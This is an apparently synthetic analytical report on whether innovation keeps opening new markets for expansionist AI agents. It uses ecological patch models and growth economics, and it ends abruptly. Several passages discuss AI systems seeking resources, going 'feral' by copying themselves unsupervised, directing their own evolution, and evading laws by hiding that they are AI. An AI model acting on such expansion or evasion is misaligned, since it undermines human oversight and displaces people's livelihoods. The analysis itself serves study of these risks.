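# Whether innovation keeps opening new niches for expansionist AI agents, or the frontier closes

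## Colonizers, competitors and what an open frontier means in an AI economy

In ecology, the competition–colonization trade-off explains how a weak species can survive beside a stronger one that needs the same ground. The weak species spreads quickly and lives wherever the strong one has not yet arrived. The strong species eventually displaces it from each site, but it can survive elsewhere as long as fires and storms keep clearing new ground. The same reasoning suggests one way people could live beside expansionist AI agents. If those agents make their living in new markets, people might keep the old ones as long as new markets keep appearing.

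Fireweed, a tall perennial of northern forests, lives this way. *Chamerion angustifolium*, a species review for the US Forest Service (Pavek, 1992), reports that a single plant may produce about 80,000 seeds a year. Researchers who trapped the plumed seeds high above a burned forest in Sweden estimated that the seeds travel 100 to 300 kilometres in a day. The seeds need strong light and bare mineral soil, and a severe fire supplies both. The plant can reach its peak two or three years after a disturbance, though it took seven in some Oregon forests. It then thins out as the trees close over it. Most of its seeds die within two years and cannot wait decades in the soil for the next fire, so some have to land on open ground soon.

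A hypothetical firm run entirely by AI agents enters a market in the first months after a new technology or regulation creates it, before any supplier there has a brand or a long contract. It can copy a working sales and engineering team in an afternoon, while a human rival has to hire one. Two years later, established companies arrive with lower costs and customers who already trust them. By the time margins fall, the firm has moved its money into a newer market, and it never enters long-established ones such as baking.

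Ecologists state the idea in terms of patches, which are sites that each hold one occupant. In an economy, a patch stands for one market position or one unit of a resource. A colonizer reaches empty patches quickly but loses them when a stronger type arrives. A competitor spreads slowly but takes and holds any patch it reaches. A disturbance, such as a fire or the failure of a firm, empties an occupied patch. *Routing Functions for Parameter Space Decomposition to Describe Stability Landscapes* summarizes a model by Levins and Culver in which the competitor can push the colonizer out of a patch, while the colonizer can enter only empty ones. The colonizer survives only if it spreads sufficiently faster than the competitor.

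That model assumes that a stronger arrival evicts the occupant at once, but seedlings don't displace grown trees that way. In later models, as *Testing the competition-colonization trade-off and its correlations with functional trait variations* explains, young plants compete for a site only after the adult there has died. Scattered patches are then not enough to keep both species alive, and the habitat has to vary too. Real markets probably fall between the two cases. A better search engine can take users within months, but it may be decades before an old hospital closes and a better one can replace it.

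A niche is broader than a patch. It is a way of making a living, which in ecology means a set of conditions and resources, and in an economy means a product, task or market that pays its supplier. An empty patch is useful only to a type whose niche it fits. Pavek notes, for example, that a gap in the canopy is not enough for fireweed if the soil beneath is still covered.

### The hopeful argument

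An expansionist agent is an AI agent or AI-run firm that puts what it earns into further growth and never reaches a point where it has enough. An AI-run fund that reinvests every dollar it makes is one example. A bounded agent, such as software that manages a clinic's appointments, can meet its aims with limited resources and then stops expanding.

The hopeful argument is that an agent seeking only growth will leave settled human niches alone out of self-interest. It puts its next dollar where that dollar will grow fastest, which is at the frontier, meaning the patches open to newcomers at a given time. There the market is expanding and a newcomer has no incumbent to dislodge. A settled human niche, an activity or resource that people already live by, offers neither advantage. Barbering, for example, grows about as fast as the population, and every town already has barbers. So the expansionist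 invests elsewhere, and people and bounded agents keep running the barbershops.

The AI firm differs from fireweed, though, which stays out of old forest because it grows badly in shade. The firm avoids barbering because it earns more elsewhere, and that reason disappears once the more profitable markets fill up. Suppose a new market returns 30 percent a year on the first million dollars and less on each further million as customers run out, while barbering returns a steady 8 percent. The agent will invest in the new market until the next million there would also earn only 8 percent. At that point, barbershops are as good an investment as any other.

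The hidden premise is that new openings keep appearing, and the number needed rises as the agents grow. Capital that compounds at 20 percent a year doubles in a little under four years, so a frontier just large enough to absorb it today has to be twice as large by then. A fixed number of new markets each year would not be enough. A closing frontier is therefore usefully defined as a lasting fall in the rate at which patches open relative to the number that exist.

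The analogy also treats people as the competitor, the type that can hold its ground against a newcomer, but people may lack that ability. If an AI-run firm can both spread faster than people and serve their existing customers better, it faces no trade-off between colonizing and competing, and only the better returns at the frontier keep it out of people's existing markets.

### Where openings come from

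New patches have three sources, and they differ in what they do to whoever was there before.

Creative destruction is the replacement of existing products and firms by better ones. It opens a market position only by displacing whoever already holds it. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich describe incumbents under constant threat from rivals that satisfy consumers better, and they add in passing that a rival may also win by manipulating consumers into buying. Either way, the incumbent loses its position, as a translator does when translation software takes over their clients.

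A new variety is a product or task that adds a market without replacing an old one. The implantable heart pacemaker is a fairly clear example, since it served patients whom no existing trade could help. Most cases are less clear. The car created a market for motels but also put carriage makers out of business, so the same invention can be a new variety in one market and creative destruction in another.

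The remaining source is new physical resources, such as a newly discovered ore body or a stretch of sea that becomes usable for wind turbines. Claiming them takes nothing from anyone if nobody was using them. That needs to be checked every time, because land that a newcomer calls empty often already has users.

New varieties and resources that really are unused support the hopeful argument, but creative destruction does not, at least when a person holds the existing niche, because the same event opens the new niche and destroys the old one. Unlike fireweed, which colonizes burned ground but does not start the fires, an expansionist firm with a better product in effect creates its own opening, and it can choose whom to displace. A count of new firms or products that combines all these sources is therefore poor evidence that people are safe, since most of the new niches might have opened by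 displacing people.

According to Pavek, a series of severe fires in Alaska can convert any type of forest into a semipermanent cover of low plants, usually fireweed and grasses. Disturbance at a moderate rate keeps the colonizer alive, but at a high enough rate it removes the forest.

### Four ways a frontier can close

The most familiar possibility is that innovations become rarer. Researchers run out of easy discoveries, or each new discovery costs more than the last, so fewer new products reach the market relative to the number that already exist. Unlike a weed, an expansionist agent can respond by spending its money on research to try to reopen the frontier.

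Open markets can also become scarcer because rivals copy them sooner, even if inventors create as many as ever. Suppose ten markets open each year and established companies take three years to enter each one. About thirty markets are then open at any moment. If the companies take six months instead, only about five are. This is not a closing frontier in the strict sense, because markets still open at the same rate, but the effect on a colonizer is much the same. This is easy to imagine with AI, since the tools that let one firm enter a market in an afternoon are also sold to its rivals.

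A hard physical limit binds when new activities need something whose supply cannot grow, such as land, or cannot grow quickly, such as electricity. This can happen even when ideas are plentiful. A firm with a good new product but no electricity to run it has to outbid an existing user, so it competes with settled activities even if it doesn't want their customers.

Finally, governments can close a frontier by law. They might refuse licences to AI-run firms or forbid them to own certain assets. This is the only one of the four closures that can also protect the settled niches, because the same statute can bar AI firms from both new and old markets. It is also the only one that an agent could undo by persuasion or evade by hiding that it is an AI.

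### Why expect expansionist agents at all

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems in a competitive economy are subject to natural selection. Selection needs only the three conditions formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some variants survive and multiply more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet all three because developers build many different systems, keep and copy the ones that perform well, and base later versions on earlier ones. Since selection among living things usually produces selfish organisms, he expected the AIs that prevail to be selfish too, and to seek power and resources.

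If two firms start with equal earnings, and one reinvests everything profitably while the other stops growing at a comfortable size, the first will own more of the economy after twenty years, whether or not anyone intended it.

Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs satisfy them too, yet many breeds became meek and obedient because people chose which dogs reproduced and killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding. Biologists commonly treat control of reproduction as the test of domestication, and AI passes that test because humans decide which systems to develop, approve and release. They argue that market pressure need not overturn this, since airlines competed for decades while flying became safer. They do accept that if AI systems went "feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing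 for computing time and money, selection could produce the dangerous traits that Hendrycks describes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a similar argument more confidently, holding that developers select AI for usefulness and that the likely result is a sycophant.

This reply is a strong argument against inborn selfishness in AI but a much weaker one against expansion. Domestication gives breeders what they want, as Boudry and Friederich's own example of fighting dogs shows, and the owners of firms often want growth. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, describes a San Francisco startup whose network of AI agents runs three small digital businesses. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions, so the system is thoroughly domesticated. The company announced a plan to buy a small business and double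 its revenue within six months. One of the three has more than doubled its monthly revenue, another is about 3 percent below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to judge. All three were already operating when Skyfall bought them, so the company did not expand by filling gaps, as a weed does.

Boudry and Friederich also set aside instrumental convergence, a separate argument for the same conclusion. This is the argument that money and resources help with almost any goal, so a capable agent may accumulate them without any history of selection. Their point about breeders does not answer it, and they do not claim otherwise.

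Humans could find it hard to keep control over copying. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population in which people penalize AI instances they judge to be self-directed, allowing each to leave fewer copies. In the simplest version, aligned instances win out if the penalty is larger than the growth they give up by being aligned. The penalty must be larger when people misjudge instances, because some self-directed instances escape it and some compliant ones receive it.

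AI systems are taking over some of the work of designing their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) argues that as they do more of it, the traits of future systems will depend partly on how well earlier ones designed and propagated their descendants. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares populations that adapt by selection alone with populations whose members direct their own evolution, and finds that self-direction adapts faster in the long run if the agents learn well enough. Boudry and Friederich anticipated that AI systems might direct their own evolution, and replied that foresight would still guide it. That is true, but the foresight would serve whatever aims the agents had, which could include growth.

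It is uncertain how common expansionist agents will be. The discussion below assumes they exist and asks whether new niches will keep opening, whether the agents will stay at the frontier while that continues or also move into niches that humans already occupy, and what the agents will do if new niches stop opening.

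## Ecological models: what happens when fewer patches open

Ecologists model the competition–colonization trade-off with a pair of equations, and solving them shows how many openings a colonizer needs to survive. If there are fewer, the colonizer dies out rather than taking over the stronger species' patches, because it cannot win them. This result is reassuring about expansionist AI agents only if they, too, cannot displace stronger competitors.

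The approach began with a study of ants. Levins and Culver (1971), in *Regional Coexistence of Species and Competition between Rare Species*, had evidence that rare predatory ants in Colorado competed with one another, although such rare species should hardly ever meet. They counted occupied patches instead of individual animals. Local populations die out and migrants start new ones, so some patches are empty at any time even without a rival. A second species makes local extinction more likely or migration less successful. Later ecologists mostly analyse a harsher rule, under which the stronger species takes over any patch it reaches. A textbook chapter, *Coexistence via competition, dispersal, and storage*, takes its two-species version of that rule from Hastings (1980) and its many-species version from Tilman (1994).

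### The two-species model

Let p₁ be the share of all patches that the competitor holds, and p₂ the colonizer's share. The competitor spreads at rate c₁ and the colonizer at rate c₂. A rate of 0.2 means that one occupied patch would found a new one every five years if every patch it reached were open to it. Disturbance empties occupied patches at rate m, so m = 0.1 means that about a tenth of them fall vacant each year. The shares then change at these rates:

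dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − p₁) − mp₁

dp₂/dt = c₂p₂(1 − p₁ − p₂) − mp₂ − c₁p₁p₂

The first term in each line counts newly won patches. The competitor can settle any patch it does not already hold, including the colonizer's, while the colonizer can settle only empty patches. The terms with m are losses to disturbance. The last term of the second line counts the colonizer's patches that the competitor takes over. The colonizer does not appear in the first line, so the competitor fares exactly as it would alone.

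The competitor's share stops changing when its gains equal its losses, which happens when c₁(1 − p₁) = m. Its equilibrium share is therefore 1 − m/c₁, which leaves m/c₁ free.

Now let a few colonizers arrive. Each patch they hold wins new ones at rate c₂ × m/c₁. It is lost to disturbance at rate m and to the competitor at rate c₁p₁, which equals c₁ − m, so the total loss rate is simply c₁. The colonizer spreads if its gains exceed its losses, that is, if

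c₂ > c₁²/m.

When it survives, its share settles at m/c₁ − c₁/c₂.

With c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.6, the colonizer spreads three times as fast. The table shows how the outcome changes with the rate of disturbance for these values.

| Disturbance (m) | Competitor's share | c₂ that the colonizer must exceed | Colonizer's share | Empty patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
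| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

At m = 0.1 both types persist. Halving the disturbance raises the threshold to 0.8, and the colonizer, at 0.6, dies out even though a quarter of all patches are empty. Each of its patches wins new ones at a rate of 0.15 a year and is lost at a rate of 0.20, so the colonizer doesn't reach empty patches fast enough to replace its losses. The number of unserved markets would therefore be a poor test of whether an AI colonizer can survive by serving them.

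The frontier can also close because the competitor speeds up. If c₁ doubles to 0.4 while m stays at 0.1, the threshold rises fourfold, from 0.4 to 1.6. The formula squares c₁ because a competitor that is twice as fast leaves half as much free space and also takes over the colonizer's patches sooner. If established companies learned to enter new markets twice as fast, a firm that relies on arriving early would have to become four times as fast to be sure of surviving, even if new markets kept opening as before.

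Too much disturbance removes the competitor. At m = 0.2 it loses patches as fast as it could ever win them, and only the colonizer remains. With these spreading rates, the two coexist only while m is between about 0.067 and 0.2. People who hope an open frontier will let them keep their settled niches need the rate of upheaval to stay within a similar range. The upper limit is the dangerous one for them, because that is where the settled type dies out.

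The equations above use the same loss rate, m, for both types, but young firms usually fail more often than old ones. *Routing Functions for Parameter Space Decomposition to Describe Stability Landscapes* uses a separate loss rate for each species. If the competitor still loses a tenth of its patches a year and the colonizer loses a fifth, the colonizer's threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.6, which is just enough to eliminate it in the worked example.

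### New patches instead of emptied ones

In these models, patches open only when their occupants disappear. Innovation can also add patches that nobody held before, so the equations need one more term. The extension below is this report's own and does not come from the ecological literature.

Suppose the total number of patches grows by a proportion g each year, and each new patch starts out empty. A type that holds a constant number of patches then sees its share shrink at rate g. This subtracts gp₁ from the first equation and gp₂ from the second, so g enters exactly where m does. The competitor's share becomes 1 − (m + g)/c₁, and the colonizer survives if

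c₂ > c₁²/(m + g).

The colonizer died out when m = 0.05, but it survives if the number of patches also grows by 5 percent a year, because that growth brings the threshold back down to 0.4. Growth in the number of patches can thus make up for an equal drop in the rate of disturbance.

New patches hurt the settled competitor much less than a higher m does, though. If it holds 750 of 1,000 patches and m rises from 0.05 to 0.1, it ends up with 500. If the number of patches instead grows by 5 percent a year, its share also falls to a half, but the total doubles every fourteen years and the competitor never has fewer than 750. Even if m + g exceeds c₁, so that its share falls towards zero, the number of patches it holds can keep rising as long as c₁ exceeds m. Similarly, barbers could become a negligible part of a growing economy while the number of barbershops increased.

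The number of patches has to grow in proportion to its current size. If the same 1,000 patches increase by a constant 50 a year, the growth rate is 5 percent at first, 2.5 percent after twenty years, and under 1.7 percent once there are more than 3,000 patches, after forty years. At about that point, m + g drops below the 0.067 that the colonizer needs, and the colonizer starts to lose ground even though 50 new patches still open every year. What sets the growth rate of new markets is a question for economic models.

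The closest published model to this extension is in *Extinction Thresholds and Metapopulation Persistence in Dynamic Landscapes* (Keymer, Marquet and colleagues, 2000). It follows a single species on a grid of fixed size where patches appear and disappear, so the number of patches levels off instead of growing. Patch loss adds to the rate at which local populations die out. In the simplified equations, if a species has a spreading rate of 1 and a local extinction rate of 0.1, and half the sites are habitable at any time, it fills 60 percent of the habitable sites when patches last ten years on average. When patches last two and a half years, the species disappears, even though the amount of habitat is the same. Markets that open often but close within months might be just as hard to live on, and a count of new markets per year would not show the difference.

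### Losing patches for good

Species can recolonise a patch after a fire, but not after it has been paved over for a car park. In *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt*, Tilman, May and colleagues (1994) studied this kind of permanent loss and found that it eliminates species in order of competitive ability, starting with the best competitor.

If a fraction D of all patches disappears for good, the competitor's share of the original landscape falls to 1 − D − m/c₁, while the colonizer's becomes m/c₁ − (1 − D)c₁/c₂. With the earlier rates and m = 0.1, losing half the patches eliminates the competitor and doubles the colonizer's share, from a sixth to a third. The competitor spreads slowly, so it has few offspring to spare when some land on destroyed patches. The colonizer loses offspring this way too, but it gains more from the competitor's decline.

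The decline can take centuries. The textbook chapter simulates five grasses, the strongest of which holds a fifth of the ground, and then removes a quarter of the habitat. At the chapter's rates, the strongest grass eventually shrinks by only about 0.25% a year, so it still looks common long after the habitat loss that dooms it. Tilman and his co-authors called such a delayed extinction an extinction debt. If something similar holds for businesses, an established trade could look healthy for years after permanently losing land or electricity it depends on to other uses.

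How much harm the loss does depends on where it falls. Loehle's *Habitat Destruction and the Extinction Debt Revisited* showed that D works like an equal cut in every species' fertility, which makes sense only if the destroyed sites are scattered among the surviving ones. Destroying a central 30-by-30 block on a 100-by-100 grid removes 9 percent of the sites, but only plants along the block's edge waste seeds on it, and Loehle put the effective cut in fertility at 0.66 percent. Repeatedly clearing the same ground adds to m instead of D. The best competitor then dies out once the total rate of disturbance reaches c₁, and Loehle found that this kind of damage harms strong competitors even more than permanent loss does.

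### When the trade-off fails

When m falls from 0.1 to 0.05 in the two-species model, the competitor's share rises from a half to three quarters, and the colonizer eventually shrinks by about 5 percent a year until it is gone. The colonizer never takes a patch from the competitor. So if expansionist agents were true colonizers and people true competitors, a closed frontier would be good for settled human niches.

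The agents can come back for those niches only if the trade-off fails. Suppose an AI type spreads at 0.6 and also wins every contest for a patch. In the equations it is now the stronger competitor, and people, who spread at 0.2, are the weaker one. To survive, people would have to spread faster than 0.6²/m, which is 3.6 at m = 0.1. More disturbance does not save them, because the AI type can persist only if its spreading rate exceeds m. The threshold is then higher than the AI's own rate, and people spread more slowly than the AI by assumption. The same holds with m + g in place of m. An open frontier therefore protects the settled type only from newcomers that are worse at holding patches.

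The ecological analogy is weakest here. Fireweed cannot use a good year to become a tree, but a firm that has earned money in new markets can spend it on the licences, brands and cheaper production that win old ones. The trade-off can also fail among plants. Kisdi and Geritz (2003), in *Competition–colonization trade-off between perennial plants*, observe that it exists only if strength uses resources that could have gone into more seeds. A plant with large seeds has strong seedlings but produces fewer of them. If strength took few resources, say because it came from a poison that is easy to make, related species would evolve about the same fertility and the stronger one would exclude the other. Software looks more like the poison than the large seed, since a developer who has made an AI agent more competent can copy the better version as easily as the worse one.

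Evidence for the trade-off in nature is mixed, even for plants and animals. *Coexistence of many species under a random competition–colonization trade-off* (Miller, Clenet and colleagues, 2024) lists findings that support it in plants, bacteria, fungi, birds and insects. But Cadotte and colleagues (2006) report that many field studies fail to detect it, perhaps because differences between places mask it or because it does not exist in the expected form. Laboratory populations allow a cleaner test.

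A strict trade-off may also be unstable if types can change. In the equations, a variant that spreads slightly more slowly but wins every contest can always invade. Repeated invasions push the spreading rate down towards m, where the population's share approaches zero. Pillay (2006), in *The ecological and evolutionary assembly of competitive communities in dynamic landscapes*, confirmed that models of this kind predict runaway evolution to extinction, and found that types can evolve together stably if the stronger one does not always win. AI developers revise their systems on purpose, so they would be very unlikely to follow a path to extinction, but they also wouldn't keep a product weak to preserve a trade-off.

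### Occupants that newcomers cannot evict

In *The competition-colonization trade-off is dead*, Yu and Wilson (2001) objected that seedlings do not displace grown trees. Without displacement, both species need varied habitat to coexist, and Yu and Wilson showed that a mix of densely and thinly scattered patches can provide it. According to Connolly and Muko (2003), theorists studying sea-floor animals that compete for space had mostly made one of the same two assumptions: either no animal can displace an adult, or the dominant species always displaces the subordinate one.

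The change matters a great deal for people in settled niches. Without evictions, both types grow only by filling vacant patches, and each declines unless the vacant share is at least m divided by its spreading rate. With m = 0.1, the colonizer alone fills the landscape until only a sixth of it is vacant. The competitor, at c₁ = 0.2, needs half of it vacant, so it shrinks by almost 7 percent a year and dies out, even though the colonizer never evicts it. Kisdi and Geritz explain that in such equations seeds reach a vacant site one at a time and mature at once, so the stronger species' competitive advantage has no effect.

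If every accountant in a town keeps their clients until retirement, and an AI firm always reaches a retiring accountant's clients before a young human colleague does, the profession passes to the AI firm within a generation or two, even if human accountants are better. Slower turnover only delays this. At m = 0.05, the human share falls by a little over 3 percent a year instead of 7. The strict model's reassuring result, that a mere colonizer never takes settled patches, therefore depends on the assumption that people can win back the patches it does take.

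Kisdi and Geritz showed that the two types can coexist after all if several seedlings compete for each vacant site. The stronger type wins wherever its seeds land, and the weaker type survives on sites those seeds happen to miss. Similarly, a city that awards a bus route to the best bidder may choose a newcomer if no strong operator has applied.

In their model, if the species with weaker seedlings lives much longer as an adult, whichever species is common may keep the other out, because long-lived adults occupy most of the sites and competing seeds die beneath them. Coexistence can also break down suddenly. In one worked case, the stronger species keeps a sizeable share as sites become scarcer, then drops to zero. It can invade again only after the number of sites rises far above its level just before the collapse. These effects weaken or vanish if newcomers can sometimes evict adults. But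 where contracts and licences protect incumbents completely, a temporary loss of human businesses might be hard to reverse.

### Living off the boom

A weed can survive next to a stronger plant even if it arrives no earlier. After farmers abandon ploughed fields at Cedar Creek in Minnesota, ragweed grows quickly while the soil is still rich in nitrogen. A slower-growing grass, little bluestem, gradually lowers the nitrogen until ragweed can no longer live there. Ragweed usually arrives first, but it would also outgrow the grass for a while if both arrived together. Pacala and Rees call this temporary advantage the successional niche in *Models Suggesting Field Experiments to Test Two Hypotheses Explaining Successional Diversity* (1998).

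They added it to the patch model by letting a patch hold both species for a time. The stronger one drives out the weaker at rate γ, so exclusion takes 1/γ years on average. In the symbols used above, their condition for the colonizer's survival is

c₂ > c₁²(γ + m)² / [m(γ + c₁)(γ + m) + c₁m(c₁ − m)].

As γ grows without limit, this threshold approaches c₁²/m again. In the earlier case with m = 0.05, the colonizer needed a rate above 0.8 and died out at 0.6. If exclusion takes two years on average, the threshold falls to about 0.58 and the same colonizer survives.

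In the extreme case, seeds of both species reach every site at once, so arriving faster gives no advantage. The weaker species then occupies m/(m + γ) of the landscape. With γ = 0.5, that is one sixth at m = 0.1 and one eleventh at m = 0.05. The weaker species becomes rarer as fewer patches open, but it does not disappear below a threshold as it does in the strict model.

For AI firms, this means early arrival may matter less than how much they can earn during a boom. Suppose large companies enter every new market in its first week. A pure colonizer, which depends on arriving first, would fail. But an AI-run firm that serves a sudden rush of customers better than the large companies do could still survive on what it earns in the two or three years before the rush subsides. It would then need new booms as much as new markets. The frontier would close gradually for such a firm, leaving it time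 to look for other business.

Pacala and Rees proposed a field experiment to distinguish between two ways a weaker species can survive, in which researchers sow enough seeds of both species that both reach every site. If the weaker species nearly disappears, it had depended on arriving first. If it persists, it had depended on the temporary abundance of resources after a site opens. A rough economic equivalent would be to check whether AI-run firms still made money in markets that established companies entered on the first day.

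The distinction also changes what the models predict about habitat loss. If the successional niche alone lets the two species coexist, and seeds are plentiful everywhere, Pacala and Rees conclude that habitat loss causes no extinctions. If seeds are limited, either species may go extinct, or neither may. In the textbook chapter's simulations, the outcome reverses completely, and the strong competitor persists after heavy habitat loss. The prediction of an extinction debt therefore applies to species that depend on the spreading trade-off, not to all cases of habitat loss.

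### Many types at once

An economy would hold many kinds of AI agents and many human trades. Miller and colleagues asked how many species can share one landscape if nobody tunes their traits to fit. They drew spreading rates at random and ranked the species so that a slower spreader always beats a faster one. Each survivor then excludes weaker competitors whose spreading rates are too close to its own. With m = 0.1 and a best competitor at 0.2, any species between 0.2 and 0.4 dies out, which is the two-species condition again. For the next survivor, the upper limit of the excluded range is its own rate squared, divided by the previous limit. A survivor at 0.6 therefore excludes everything up to 0.9, whereas one at 0.45, just above the previous limit, excludes only up to about 0.51 and leaves more room for weaker competitors.

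On average, about half of the species in a random pool survived, whether the pool held two species or more than a thousand. It was extremely unlikely that every species would survive or that nearly all would die out. The best competitor always persisted, but the others each had about an even chance whatever their rank, apart from small deviations near the ends of the ranking. On these assumptions, a human trade that is the second-best competitor in its field would be little safer than one that is the tenth-best.

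When species from a fixed pool arrive one at a time and can try again after failing, the same species survive as if all had arrived together. But when each arrival is a new species that gets only one chance, the number of survivors grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Miller and colleagues proved a lower bound on the average number of survivors, which is about five after 300 attempts and ten after some 44,000. Considerably more species survived in their simulations, but growth slowed in the same way. New AI products are probably more like these new species than like species from a fixed pool. If so, most would fail or replace an existing type, so a stream of new kinds of agent doesn't by itself show that there is room for all of them.

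Limited space also restricts how many species can coexist. According to *Competition and species packing patchy environments* (2002), when the number of sites is finite, the number of species in the standard equations grows only with the logarithm of the number of sites. It grows faster in models that track individuals, and faster still if those individuals compete mainly with their neighbours. Customers who prefer local suppliers might therefore keep more kinds of business alive than a single world market would.

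Critics have objected that the model assumes the weaker type loses every contest, however slight its disadvantage, that new arrivals displace adults, and that offspring can reach every patch equally easily. Miller and colleagues reply that coexistence often remains possible, or becomes easier, when these assumptions are relaxed. They concede that their result depends on a strict trade-off, which is the assumption most in doubt for AI agents.

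### Putting an economy into the equations

The thresholds mean little without estimates of the rates, and small errors in the data can change those estimates a lot. The textbook chapter estimates the rates for an abandoned field where perennial plants eventually cover 95 percent of the ground, which implies that m is 5 percent of the perennials' spreading rate. If 1 percent of the ground is bare, the model implies that annual plants spread about a hundred times as fast as perennials. If 2 percent is bare, they spread only about fifty times as fast. Statistical offices count firms and jobs, but they don't measure the economic equivalent of bare ground, which is viable market positions that nobody has filled.

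The analyst also chooses the size of a patch. In the chapter, a site can be a spot of soil big enough for one plant or an entire field. In an economy, it could be one customer contract, one shop or a whole industry, and m differs for each because contracts end every year while industries can last for centuries. The same frontier will therefore look wide open to an analyst who picks the contract and nearly closed to one who picks the industry.

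The directions of change are more reliable than the models' numbers. Faster followers hurt a colonizer, a constant number of new markets eventually becomes too few, and a newcomer that is better at everything displaces the settled type however many markets open. These results follow from how gains and losses add up and don't require exact rates.

The equations leave out choice. Every patch is worth the same, nobody pays for one, and a colonizer that runs short of openings cannot save, borrow, buy a competitor or lobby to change the rules. The equations also treat disturbance as external, whereas an expansionist firm can create its own openings. In the worked example, if the firm caused enough business failures to raise m from 0.1 to 0.2, the settled type would end up with no patches.

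## Economic models: whether innovation keeps opening markets

In the patch equations, a colonizer that lives on new markets needs the number of markets to keep growing in proportion to the number that already exist. Some economic models of long-run growth attribute such growth to new varieties, and others to creative destruction.

### New kinds of product

Romer (1989), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, gave the standard account of growth through new varieties. Suppose an economy has L workers and K machines, and the machines come in A different kinds. If the machines are spread evenly over the kinds, output is

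Y = L^(1−α) K^α A^(1−α).

With α at one third, doubling the number of kinds of machine raises output by 59 percent, even if the total number of machines and workers stays the same. This is because each extra machine of the same kind adds less, just as a tenth hammer helps a carpenter much less than a first drill.

Any number of people can use the design for a drill at once, which economists call nonrivalry. Its inventor can still stop some of them, for instance with a patent, and the monopoly profit pays for the research. Because every researcher can draw on every earlier design, a research workforce of size H adds new ones at the rate

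dA/dt = δHA,

where δ measures how productive the researchers are. If they add 20 designs a year when 1,000 exist, they add 40 a year when 2,000 exist. The growth rate, δH, stays constant without a single extra researcher.

The argument that innovation keeps opening niches is strongest in a model where no design becomes obsolete. A newcomer then takes nobody's market, and new markets appear in proportion to existing ones indefinitely. That growth requires discovery to get easier exactly as fast as the stock of ideas grows.

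### Better versions of the same product

Joseph Schumpeter described capitalism in 1942 as a process of creative destruction, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt turned the idea into a growth model in 1992. In their model, products improve step by step, and whoever makes the latest improvement earns a monopoly profit until someone else improves on it.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) uses a version of this model in which better products arrive at random, on average H times a year, so a monopoly lasts 1/H years on average. If a monopoly earns a profit of π a year and investors discount the future at rate r, it is worth π/(r + H) when it begins. The table uses a profit of $10 million a year and a discount rate of 5 percent.

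| Better versions per year (H) | Average life of a monopoly | Value of each monopoly | Value of all monopolies won in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | $66.7 million | $6.7 million |
| 0.5 | 2 years | $18.2 million | $9.1 million |
| 2 | 6 months | $4.9 million | $9.8 million |

A twentyfold increase in the pace of innovation raises the available winnings by less than 50%. These winnings can never exceed the market's profit of $10 million a year unless the better versions also enlarge the market. Counting product launches would therefore suggest that the frontier was opening twenty times faster, even though an expansionist agent would have little more room to invest than before.

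Faster replacement also weakens the reason to innovate. A firm pays for research because it expects a monopoly, and it expects a shorter one if many rivals will be doing research next year.

### More combinations than anyone can test

Neither account explains where the ideas come from. Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. Edison, for example, combined his lamp with the existing system for piping gas to get the idea of lighting homes from a central electric network. Possible combinations multiply so quickly that ideas are never scarce. Weitzman argues that growth is limited by the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones.

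A hundred ideas make 4,950 possible pairs. Suppose researchers can test 1,000 pairs a year and one in a hundred yields a new idea. After a year they have ten new ideas, and the 110 ideas now make 5,995 pairs. They have tested 1,000 pairs and created 1,045, so the backlog of untested pairs grows by 45 in the first year and by 145 in the second.

Combining ideas keeps a frontier open only if successes are frequent enough to replace the pairs that testing uses up. If only one pair in 500 works, each success takes 500 tests and creates little more than 100 new pairs to try, so the researchers run out of pairs when they have about 112 ideas.

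AI could raise testing capacity, but by much more in some fields than in others. A program can check in seconds whether a piece of software works, while a drug still has to go through a trial in which patients take it for months. If Weitzman is right about the limit, new markets would open fastest where testing is easiest, and rivals could probably test their own versions easily there too.

### When ideas get harder to find

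Later growth models drop Romer's assumption about how fast discovery gets easier. They are called semi-endogenous, because research causes growth but something outside the model, usually population, sets the long-run rate. In the usual form, L researchers add to the stock of ideas A at the rate

dA/dt = θL^λ A^φ.

The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the results. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects new discovery. In Romer's model, φ = 1. If φ is below 1, growth slows unless research effort keeps rising, and if it is below zero, each discovery makes the next one harder.

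Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, θL^λ/A^(1−φ). It stays constant only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, this requires

g = λn/(1 − φ).

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, take λ = 1 and φ = −2 from earlier work on how research productivity has declined. With these values, ideas grow by 1 percent a year if research effort grows by 3 percent a year, and research effort has to increase eightfold for knowledge to double.

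If the number of markets grows at the same rate as knowledge, patches grow at that 1 percent rate. The colonizer in the earlier example, with disturbance at 5 percent a year, needed patch growth of about 1.7 percent, so it would die out.

If research effort stops growing, the growth rate of ideas falls to half a percent after about 33 years and to a quarter of a percent after a century. Research never stops producing new ideas, but after a century it produces 60 percent fewer per year than when effort stopped growing, so the frontier still closes.

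The equation also shows how much research an expansionist agent would have to fund to reopen the frontier. If it doubles research effort once, growth jumps from 1 to 2 percent and then drifts back to 1, and knowledge ends up 26 percent higher than it would have been. To keep growth at 2 percent, the agent has to increase research effort by 6 percent a year, doubling it about every twelve years, for as long as it wants the frontier open.

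### Researchers that run on computers

Computing power can grow by 6 percent a year, unlike human populations. If AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers is proportional to computing power, n is the growth rate of computing power. If computing power grows by 30 percent a year and the exponents stay the same, the stock of ideas grows by 10 percent a year and doubles in about seven years.

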